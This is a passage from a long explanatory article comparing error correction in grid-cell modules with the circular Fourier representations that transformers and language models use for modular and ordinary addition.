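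How large the gap can be is a packing problem. Sreenivasan and Fiete cut the cube at right angles to its main diagonal, so that each strand pierces the slice at one point. The slice has N − 1 dimensions and a volume of about √(6/π), or 1.38, for any large N. The number of points grows in proportion to R/λ, where R is the range that the animal uses and λ is the typical period. If the points are well spread out, each can sit at the centre of its own ball, and the balls share the volume of the slice. A ball of volume v in n dimensions has a radius of about √(n/2πe) × v^(1/n). The gap d between strands is twice the radius, so for a large number of modules

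d ≈ 0.48 × √N × (λ/R)^(1/(N − 1))

Because of the exponent, a longer range reduces the gap less when there are more modules. Making the range ten times longer reduces the gap by more than half with four modules, but only by about a fifth with twelve.

The total noise also grows with √N, because every module contributes its own error. The gap grows as fast as the noise as long as each new module multiplies the range by no more than a fixed factor. The range can therefore grow exponentially while the tolerable error per module stays the same. With many modules, the total noise varies less relative to its typical size, so if that size is below half the gap, the chance of landing on the wrong strand approaches zero.

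The formula overestimates the gap because Sreenivasan and Fiete assume that the balls fill about 80% of the slice, while even good packings in many dimensions fill far less. The true gap could be about half as large, though it would still grow with N in the same way. For the rat with four modules, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 of a cycle instead of 0.45.

Whether the strands are well spread out depends on the periods. Vágó and Ujfalussy express the range, in units of the smallest period, as

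range = (c/δ)^(N − 1)

where δ is the largest phase error and c measures how well the periods work together. The theoretical maximum of c is 0.5. With two modules, c is 0.28 for the golden ratio but almost 0 for some ratios right next to it. With ten, it lies between 0.2 and 0.4 for almost all the sets of periods they tried.

For ten modules with a fixed phase error, changing c by a factor of two changes the range by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. For a fixed range, the same change in c alters the tolerable phase error only by a factor of two. A brain that uses its spare range for error correction therefore needs finely tuned periods even less than one that uses the full range.

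### The comparison with a conventional population code

In a conventional population code, each neuron fires in one part of the range, as an idealized place cell does. Sreenivasan and Fiete compare such a code with the grid code, giving both the same number of neurons, the same kind of spiking noise and the same range. They measure precision by Fisher information, which is higher the more a small change of position alters the activity relative to its noise. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of position can have. If the tuning curves cover the same fraction of a cycle in both codes, the grid code's Fisher information is larger by a factor of

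(R/λ)²

The conventional code spreads a single cycle over the whole range, so a phase error of 1% is an error of 1% of the range. In the grid code, the same phase error is an error of 1% of a period. For a range of 300 m and periods of half a metre, the grid code's typical error would be 600 times smaller.

The real advantage is smaller, because the grid code loses some local precision by keeping its strands apart, and narrower firing fields would improve the conventional code. Sreenivasan and Fiete estimate that twelve modules would have about a hundredth of the error of a conventional code with optimal fields over 300 m.

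This advantage exists only if the range is much longer than one period. Over a single period, each grid cell has just one field, so the grid code is a conventional code. The range must also be much shorter than the maximum that the phases can distinguish, because otherwise the strands fill the torus so densely that a small phase error can move a point closer to the wrong strand.

One objection is that this comparison leaves out the neurons needed for decoding. Sreenivasan and Fiete's decoder has one cell for each place, so the number of decoder cells grows in proportion to the range. If the conventional code gets the same number of extra neurons, the grid code loses its exponential advantage. Its error is still 40 to 50 times smaller over 300 m if each module has at least 1,000 neurons.

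Sreenivasan and Fiete argue that a conventional code needs a separate readout, just as the grid code does. A path integrator has to treat all positions alike, so a later stage must add information about where the animal is likely to be. In their simulation, a conventional code with such a readout accumulated squared error about a third as fast as a larger conventional code without one. The grid code with the same readout accumulated squared error about a twelfth as fast as the conventional code with the readout.

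This reply makes the comparison fairer, but the decoder still has to fit in the brain. With one cell every 10 cm, it would need 3,000 cells to cover a 300 m line and nine million to cover a square with sides of 300 m, which is several times the number of neurons in a rat's hippocampus.

Fewer place cells would be needed if each had several fields. Sreenivasan and Fiete simulated a readout in which a group of four cells represents each place and a cell can belong to several groups. The readout still corrected errors, but it needed 15 modules instead of 12 for similar accuracy. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* (Yim, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) reports a limit on multi-field place cells. If a place cell adds up its grid inputs and fires above a threshold, every arrangement of its fields is possible only within a distance equal to the sum of the grid periods. For the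 rat with four modules, that distance is about 2.5 m.

### A network that realigns the phases

Sreenivasan and Fiete's network has a layer of grid modules and a layer of place-like readout cells. During learning without noise, connections strengthen between cells that are active together, so each readout cell receives input from the grid cells that fire at its place. The readout cell with the strongest total input then wins. To a good approximation, it is the cell whose place x gives the largest value of

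Σ cos(2π(φᵢ(x) − φᵢ))

where φᵢ is the current phase of module i, as a fraction of a cycle, and φᵢ(x) is the phase it should have at x. Each term is 1 if the two phases agree and −1 if they are half a cycle apart. When the noise is small and independent in each module, the winner is close to the most probable position. It then sends activity back to the grid cells, which resets every module to the phase that belongs to x.

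The network still works when its wiring is imperfect. Sreenivasan and Fiete deleted 5% of the connections and randomly changed the strength of the others by about 2%. After a simulated walk of 9 m, the median error was 34 cm, practically the same as with intact connections. A conventional code with the same number of encoding neurons was off by about 78 m, because its 600 cells had to cover a range of 300 m.

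The correction has to come often enough. When the readout cells' places were 50 cm apart, the phases drifted far out of alignment before the animal reached the first one, and the network then almost always selected the wrong place.

Sreenivasan and Fiete also tested the network in two dimensions, with an animal sitting still for 36 seconds in a 3 m square. With nine modules and correction, every readout was correct. Without correction, the estimated position drifted by as much as 131 cm, compared with about 31 cm for a conventional code.

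With five modules, even the corrected grid code did worse than the conventional code. It became almost perfect once the range was restricted in another way, by limiting the readout to places near its previous estimate. An animal that runs at no more than 50 cm per second can't be more than 10 cm from where it was 200 milliseconds earlier, so most of the strands are irrelevant at any given moment. Since recordings have found only four or five modules in a rat, error correction in real animals probably depends on a restriction of this kind.

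### Keeping the modules in step

The uncorrected code did badly because its modules drifted independently. *Velocity coupling of grid cell modules enables stable embedding* (Mosheiff and Burak, 2019) describes this as the main difficulty with the grid code. Even if a rat sits still and each module drifts by only a few centimetres, the position that best matches all the modules' patterns may jump to the other side of the room.

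Mosheiff and Burak compare the modules to two meshing gears of different sizes that turn as an object moves along a line. The two angles together identify the object's position over a long distance, but if one gear slips, the angles match a different position. Fixing the gears together so that their angles were always equal would prevent slipping, but it would reduce the range to a single turn. Meshing teeth tie the gears' speeds together while still allowing many combinations of angles, which keeps the range long.

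Their model couples grid modules in the same way. In its one-dimensional version, each module has two rings of neurons, one pushing the module's bump of activity to the right and the other to the left. At any phase, the difference in total activity between the rings is a good estimate of how fast the phase is changing. Each module sends this estimate to the others as an additional movement signal and feeds it back to itself with the opposite sign.

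In Mosheiff and Burak's model with two modules, each module receives a signal from the other module and negative feedback. At the strengths they chose, these two signals cancel when the modules move in step, so the modules respond normally to the animal's movement. When the modules move in opposite directions, the signals add up and reduce the response to about a fortieth of normal.

Mosheiff and Burak tested a two-dimensional version with three modules on 20 seconds of a real rat's path, repeating the simulation 100 times with different noise in each module's movement signal. By the end, the decoded position had jumped in nearly all the runs without coupling and in none of the runs with it. When the noise came from the grid cells' random spiking, coupling made jumps much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

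Velocity coupling prevents errors but does not correct them. Every combination of phases is equally stable in the model, so if two modules get out of step, nothing realigns them. The coupling also does not remove drift that all the modules share, although averaging the noise over three modules made this drift grow more slowly.

Drift shared by the modules moves the point along its strand, so correcting it requires information from outside the grid system. Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015) found that error in the grid code grows with time and distance travelled, and that encounters with boundaries correct it. Smuga-Otto describes their study in *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*.

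Place cells could also supply landmark information. In *Place cells dynamically refine grid cell activities to reduce error accumulation*, Fernandez-Leon, Uysal and Ji (2022) modelled place cells that respond to visual features and nearby walls as well as to grid cells. As place fields formed in the model, their feedback reduced the accumulated error in the grid cells, with fields close to the animal contributing most. But this feedback requires learned connections between particular places and particular phases. Mosheiff and Burak think such connections are unlikely to form immediately in a new environment, where velocity coupling would already work.

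### Evidence from recordings

In *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated from external cues*, Waaga, Agmon and colleagues (2022) tested whether real modules drift together. They recorded 842 grid cells in four rats foraging in a round arena 150 cm wide, first in complete darkness and then with the lights on. Four of the five recording sessions included three modules, and the fifth included two. In the dark, the position decoded from all the cells was often tens of centimetres from the rat's true position.

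Waaga and colleagues then decoded each module separately. During the worst stretches in the dark, the joint estimate was about 30 cm off, but the modules still agreed to within a few centimetres. In one session, the single-module estimates were on average only about 1 cm farther from the joint estimate in the dark than in the light.

This method guaranteed some agreement, because a single module matches many places and Waaga and colleagues always chose a match near the joint estimate. To check whether the method alone explained the agreement, they shifted the modules' maps independently, and the disagreement rose sharply. A second analysis measured how well any single continuous path fitted all the spikes. Both analyses showed that most of the drift in the dark was common to all the modules.

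A shared error in the animal's sense of its own speed or direction would shift all the modules together, even without error correction. That probably doesn't fully explain why they stay aligned, since each module should also have its own noise. In Sreenivasan and Fiete's two-dimensional simulation, a module of 1,024 neurons had a random phase error of 0.039 of a cycle every 200 milliseconds. Independent errors of that size would add up to about half a cycle in 36 seconds, but the rats spent 50 to 60 minutes in the dark. Unless real modules are far less noisy, something must keep them aligned.

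Waaga and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, which could be velocity coupling, feedback from place cells, or leftover cues such as smells and contact with the walls. *A theory of joint attractor dynamics in the hippocampus* proposes repeating this kind of experiment with hippocampal input switched off, which would show whether place cells are necessary.

Waaga and colleagues point out that this coordination may be compatible with the earlier finding that some modules rescale and others don't when a wall moves. Contact with a wall might reset the modules' phases by different amounts, but the modules could still move in step while the rat crosses the middle of the box.

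Modules can change independently when a rat moves to a different room. Lykken, Kanter and colleagues (2025), in *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, recorded several modules and place cells together as rats moved between familiar environments. Each module's phase shifted by a different amount as the place cells switched to an unrelated pattern, called global remapping. When training conditions made the modules' shifts more similar, the place cells changed only partially. Lykken (2026), in *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules during hippocampal remapping*, reports that partial remapping occurred when at least one pair of modules kept the same relative phase.

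These results are compatible with the coordination that Waaga and colleagues found. Velocity coupling keeps modules in step during movement but allows any starting combination of phases, so each room can have its own combination and therefore its own set of strands on the torus. If the brain must also identify the room from the phases, extra rooms crowd the strands and reduce redundancy. With four modules, ten tracks of equal length would reduce the gap between strands by more than half compared with one track. If other cues identify the room, only that room's strands matter, so extra rooms don't reduce redundancy.

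Error correction between grid modules has so far only been shown to be possible. Waaga and colleagues observed that modules agree, but they did not observe a disagreement being corrected by combining the modules' phases. In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues claim more than this evidence shows when they write that such codes "have been observed to protect states against neural spiking noise".

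A direct test would be to stimulate one module to shift its phase, then record all the modules over the next few seconds. If velocity coupling is the only mechanism, the shifted module should stay misaligned with the others. If the brain has a correcting loop like Sreenivasan and Fiete's, a small shift should disappear, but a shift larger than the code can correct should make all the modules jump to phases that together encode a different place.

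## How small networks add numbers modulo a prime

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. For 100 and 50, for example, the output should be 37, because 150 exceeds 113 by 37. The network has one attention layer with four heads (units that each move information separately) and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it became almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

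Later work kept the formula that the January 2023 account gave for the network's scores, but changed the explanation of how the network computes them. The modulus, 113, is prime, so it has no smaller factors that could serve as the moduli of a residue number system, yet the network still uses several circles.

### From two numbers to a score

The embedding places each number on a few circles. On the circle with frequency k, adding 1 moves a number by k/113 of a turn, so the period is 113/k. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with periods from about 8.1 down to 2.2. The number 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn on the circle with frequency 14, and 50 lies at 22/113, ignoring whole turns.

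The attention and MLP layers then have to add these phases to get 66/113, the phase of 37. Adding phases in coordinates requires the products in the rotation formulas. An attention head can compute some of these products because it multiplies the values it copies by a weight that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads in which both the weight and the copied values follow the same single frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the embedding's circles. By the end of the MLP layer, the activity contains the cosine and sine of the phase of a + b on all five circles.

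The last step gives every candidate answer c a score. On each circle, the network multiplies the coordinates of the sum by those of c and adds the two products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This step is linear because the coordinates of c are fixed weights. With p for the modulus and αₖ for the weight of frequency k, the total is

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For the correct answer, 37, every angle is zero and every cosine is 1. A wrong answer can be very close to 37 on one circle and far from it on another. On the circle with frequency 14, 45 is 1/113 of a turn from 37 and its cosine is 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, it is almost opposite 37 and its cosine is −0.99. The cosines all peak at the correct answer, but their other peaks fall in different places, so they largely cancel.

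### Evidence that the network uses the circles

The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores. It has only five adjustable weights.

To show that the network depends on the circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. They did the same with the output of the MLP layer, where, according to the theory, only ten directions matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

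Four more networks with the same design each used three or four frequencies, but not the same ones. Networks with other amounts of training data, a second layer, or a modulus of 53 or 109 used two to five. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, used five to nine. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout creates a need for redundancy. However, these networks were trained with dropout instead of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that may have removed weaker frequencies from the other networks.

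The result also extends to other network architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in a recurrent network and confirms, by changing the weights, that accuracy depends on these frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the score formula as established. In its tests with a modulus of 31, a trigonometric function fitted only to the training pairs gave the right answer for every other pair.

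### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described an alternative, the pizza, that doesn't need to multiply its inputs. The pizza places a and b on a circle and starts from the midpoint of the straight line between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so that line identifies the sum. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices.

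The midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. Absolute values do this, and an MLP layer can compute them easily. The midpoint's direction is half the phase of the sum, give or take half a turn. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, the absolute values also double that angle to the full phase. The score on one circle becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

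The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, so for those pairs the circle barely distinguishes one candidate from another.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with a modulus of 59. In one network they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so attention could not multiply. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, and its errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as the extra factor predicts. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a network with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues describe using several circles as an error correction mechanism, because a pair that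 gives the wrong answer on one circle usually gives the right answer on another.

Later work brought the two procedures closer together. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined many MLPs and transformers and found that a typical first-layer neuron receives the sum of two waves, one in a and one in b, with the same frequency. Another formula from school trigonometry shows why this is useful:

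cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

The sum of the waves contains half the phase of a + b, scaled by a factor that depends on a − b. The neuron then sets negative values to zero, which adds a component at twice that angle, the full phase of a + b. A layer of such neurons can therefore produce the products that Nanda and colleagues found in its output, even if no earlier step multiplies the inputs.

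McCracken and colleagues also explained why only about a third of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' earlier study had embeddings that looked circular, while others formed lines or looping curves. The lines and looping curves appear when the two axes of a plot come from circles with different frequencies.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the shape formed by all the neurons that share a frequency. They showed that the shape depends on the phase shifts that each neuron applies to a and to b. If the two shifts are equal, the points for all the input pairs form a flat disc, which is the pizza's set of midpoints. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus whose two angles are the phases of a and b. (A grid module's torus is different, because its two angles describe a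 single position.)

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Three designs nearly always had equal shifts, which gives discs: networks with constant attention, networks with learned attention, and MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings. The fourth design, MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side, formed tori. One of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, the published example of a clock, also had a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

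This conclusion is well supported for the input to the first layer of neurons, but it is too broad for the whole network. In later layers and in the scores, the points move onto a circle or ring that represents the phase of the sum. Some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention already carry part of that phase, and one of Zhong and colleagues' measures still separates the two kinds of transformer, with some overlap. It seems that learned attention does a little of the multiplying and the MLP does most of it.

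Having several circles matters more for a network with a disc than for one with a torus. On a disc, all the neurons of one frequency respond weakly to the same input pairs, so the network needs another circle to handle those pairs well. On a torus, the neurons differ in which pairs they respond to weakly, so one circle can handle all pairs about equally well.

### One circle is enough to identify the answer

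When the modulus p is prime, a single circle is enough to identify a number, whereas a single residue in a residue number system is not. No frequency from 1 to p − 1 shares a factor with p, so each circle puts all p numbers at different points, and the frequency changes only their order. Adding four more circles therefore does not extend the range.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that one frequency can be enough for a network too. For an odd prime, a sufficiently wide layer with random phases almost certainly gives the right answer whatever nonzero frequencies its neurons have, even if they all share one. McCracken and colleagues found trained networks with a single frequency, but only rarely and with extreme training settings.

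More circles increase the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. With a modulus of 13 and frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1. Its neighbours are 1/13 of a turn away and score cos(2π/13), or 0.89, which leaves a margin of 0.11. Any other single frequency gives the same margin, since the answers fall on the same 13 points of the circle.

When frequency 5 is added, two numbers that differ by 1 are still adjacent on the first circle but are 5/13 of a turn apart on the second, where the cosine is −0.75. The total score for an answer that is off by 1 drops to 0.14. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now off by 2 or 3 and score 0.69. The right answer scores 2, so the margin is 1.31.

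Part of this increase occurs because adding a second cosine doubles the highest possible score. For a fair comparison, the last column keeps the total weight of the circles constant.

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Margin | Margin with total weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
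| 1, 3 and 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| 1 to 6 | 6 | −0.50 | 6.50 | 1.08 |

At equal total weight, frequencies 1 and 5 together still have almost six times the margin of frequency 1 alone. Frequencies 1 and 2 have a much smaller margin than 1 and 5, because numbers that are adjacent on the first circle are still close together on the second.

Extra circles do not increase the average gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. On any circle, the cosines of all 13 candidates add up to zero. The right answer contributes 1, so the twelve wrong ones add up to −1 and average −1/12. At a total weight of 1, the average gap is therefore always 13/12, or 1.08. With one circle, this gap is very uneven: numbers on the far side of the circle score almost −1, while the neighbours score 0.89. A well-chosen second circle makes the gaps more even. With all six frequencies they are equal, and the margin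 reaches its maximum. (Frequencies 7 to 12 only repeat the same circles in the opposite direction.)

In a pizza network, the second circle makes an even larger difference for some pairs. On the circle with frequency 1, the numbers 0 and 6 are nearly opposite, so the extra factor is 0.12 and the margin falls to 0.014. On the circle with frequency 5, they are less than a third of a turn apart and the factor is 0.57. Together the two circles give a margin of 0.28, twenty times the margin from the first circle alone.

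For the prime 113, a single circle has a margin of only 0.0015, so a network using one circle would have to compute its scores very precisely or make them very large to be confident of the answer. If Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies had equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be 16 away from the right one and would score 2.59 out of 5. Scaled to a total weight of 1, the margin would be 0.48, about 300 times that of a single circle.

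### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and MLPs all carry out the same procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number by intersecting sets called cosets. Modulo 91, for example, the coset of numbers with residue 3 modulo 7 and the coset of numbers with residue 10 modulo 13 share only the number 10.

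A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one circle. For a modulus of 13, the five numbers around 0 on the circle with frequency 1 are 11, 12, 0, 1 and 2. On the circle with frequency 5, they are 10, 5, 0, 8 and 3. Only 0 is in both sets, so two circles that each give a rough answer can together give an exact one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes much the same process as a majority vote among neurons that each respond to a single frequency.

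This picture explains why so few frequencies are enough. A wrong answer gets a high score only if it is close to the right one on most of the circles. If the frequencies are random, the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of circles, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. The number of frequencies needed therefore grows with the logarithm of p. In one version of McCracken and colleagues' formula, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

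m > ln p

then there is at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by 0.16m or more. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, which agrees with the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network. A modulus of a million would need only 14. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which exaggerates the gap for numbers far apart on a circle, so the formula is an estimate and not a strict guarantee.

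In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, with moduli up to about 5,000, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically, except in MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding. Those networks used every available frequency, which gives the largest possible margin. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

The claim of a universal procedure is weaker than it sounds, because every neuron whose input follows a cosine satisfies McCracken and colleagues' theorem, as they acknowledge. Such a neuron is active on one arc of a circle, and a set of numbers on one arc is by definition an approximate coset. The substantial finding is that neurons in so many different networks follow cosines of a single frequency.

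Composite moduli are a better test of the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem, because a network could use the exact theorem for them. With modulus 91, frequency 7 gives the residue modulo 13 and frequency 13 gives the residue modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs from 100,000 random starting points and found that these frequencies were no more common than others. The distribution was also uniform for the prime 89. With modulus 66, by contrast, all their designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

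Differences in margin may explain the result for 91. Two numbers that differ by 14 have the same residue modulo 7 and neighbouring residues modulo 13, so frequencies 7 and 13 have a margin of only 0.11. Frequencies 1 and 10, which share no factor with 91, have a margin of 0.19. If training favours large margins, it should not favour the residue number system with moduli 7 and 13. The networks also tended to avoid pairs like 1 and 2 in the table. Those that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4.

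### Points on a wound line

The phases on two circles can serve as coordinates on a torus, as the phases of grid modules did. With a modulus of 13 and frequencies 1 and 5, counting from 0 to 12 and back to 0 traces a closed line that winds around the torus once in one direction and five times in the other. The 13 numbers are points on this line. The frequency 5 is a good choice because it arranges the points in a square grid, where each is 0.28 of a cycle from its nearest neighbours, compared with only 0.08 of a cycle on one circle.

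Most combinations of the two phases match no number, so the code is redundant. A phase error of 0.04 of a cycle is enough to produce a wrong answer with one circle, but with two circles the network can tolerate errors of up to about 0.1 of a cycle on both at once.

Sreenivasan and Fiete's model of grid cells also uses this score formula, with different weights, to select the winning readout cell. The network's candidate answers correspond to places in that model.

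The analogy is closest if the inputs could also be fractions. The circle with frequency 14 would then repeat every 8.1 units, the longest period of the five. Together the five would repeat only after 113 units, so they would extend each other's range as grid modules do. With whole numbers, a single circle never repeats within the range. One circle would therefore be enough for a perfectly precise reader, but even perfect precision would not let a single grid module identify a place beyond its own period.

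The distinction is less sharp when phases are read imprecisely. If only about five phases can be told apart on each circle, one circle sorts 113 numbers into about five groups, and the network needs the other circles to find the answer. For a fixed margin per circle, the largest usable modulus grows exponentially with the number of circles, just as the range of a grid code grows with the number of modules. Under the condition m > ln p, each extra circle multiplies the largest usable modulus by about 2.7. Fiete and colleagues' fitted curve for grid modules has the same factor, but this is a coincidence, because both factors depend on how much error the calculation allows.

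Noise in grid cells is random, whereas a trained transformer's errors are systematic because it does the same computation every time. One example is the pizza algorithm's weak response to numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The transformer also reads its phases only once and does not reset them as the grid model does. But only 113 points on the line are valid answers, so the transformer can remove errors along the line, which the grid readout cannot.

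McCracken and colleagues tested the robustness of one MLP by multiplying the weights of all the neurons that shared a frequency by random factors. The loss stayed stable even when the factors typically changed a weight by about a fifth (a standard deviation of 0.225 in their natural logarithm). They also found that deeper networks used fewer frequencies but had larger margins, and they interpret this as an error-correcting code in which later layers repeat the work of the first. Repeating a computation can raise the right answer's score, but they did not introduce an error in one layer and check whether the next layer removed it.

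## How language models represent and add ordinary numbers

Language models use circles to represent ordinary numbers, although circles have no obvious use in ordinary addition, which does not wrap round. The sum of 60 and 60 is 120, not 7 as it would be modulo 113. The models learn these circles while being trained to predict the next token of general text. The circles' periods follow decimal notation, whereas the networks trained on addition modulo 113 learned different frequencies in each training run.

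### Rough size and units digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned it on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. After every layer, they converted the residual stream into scores for the possible answers, which the model normally does only after the last layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it.

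Some layers raised the scores of numbers near 108, the answer to 15 + 93, while others raised the scores of all numbers that share a residue with 108. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of all even numbers. The strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The period of 2.5 gives a second circle for modulus 5, with the residues in a different order.

Zhou and colleagues tested what each group of periods does by filtering it out of the layers' outputs. Removing all periods longer than about 10 cut accuracy to 6%, and removing the shorter ones cut it to 27%. When they removed the long periods from the MLP layers, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Removing the short periods from the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6.

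A nested code should fail in this way, since its long periods fix the rough value and its short periods refine it. In a residue number system, no single residue gives the rough value. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, a decoder that loses the residue modulo 7 cannot distinguish 10 from 25, 40 or 100, and losing either of the other residues confuses numbers that are similarly far apart.

The circles come from pretraining, not from training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it showed no circles and reached only 94% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 model trained the same way reached 54%, but reached 100% when it started with pretrained token embeddings.

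### A helix with four circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had modelled these representations as circles, although Kantamneni and Tegmark note that they had limited causal evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves combined several circles with a straight line in one formula for the state of the residual stream at a number a:

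h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(a) is a list of nine quantities, and the matrix C assigns each of them a direction in activation space. One circle and a line would give an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of four circles and one line a generalized helix. The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so its circle reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

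The evidence is weaker for the period of 100 than for the others. The short periods stood out in the spectrum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long ones. They chose 100 partly because the signal there was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by activation patching, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, the model's own state for the right number raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the states vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms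 as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

However, the helix is only part of the representation. The nine strongest directions worked better than the helix when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0.

GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of a + b, and later MLPs convert it into output scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock procedure, but they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. The helix fit at the last position was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspected that it adds partly by other methods. Their results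 apply to numbers that occupy one token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs a further step to combine them.

### Circles for days and months

The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

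Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143. In one layer at a time of both models, they moved the point for the starting day or month to another place on its circle and set the rest of the layer's state to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state.

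The experiment shows only that the models read the starting month from the circle. It doesn't establish that they add four months to January by turning its point through a third of the circle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly. Mistral and Llama failed at plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the guess on Llama 3.1 8B and found it wrong. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February.

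Llama's mistakes had already suggested this. With steps of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell later. If Llama were adding months on a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing any other month. Longer steps can't explain the whole difference, because most of the errors with steps of up to 12 months also came from answers past December. Llama showed the same pattern with days of the week and hours of the day.

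Feucht and colleagues next looked for where the addition happens. For each layer, they searched for a set of at most 16 directions whose contents they could swap between two prompts to change the answer as if only the month, only the number of months or only the result had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month and the number of months separately. Just after it, swapping the month mostly stopped working and swapping the result began to work. The same layer stood out for days, hours and plain sums. The circle of months did not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the month and the number of months.

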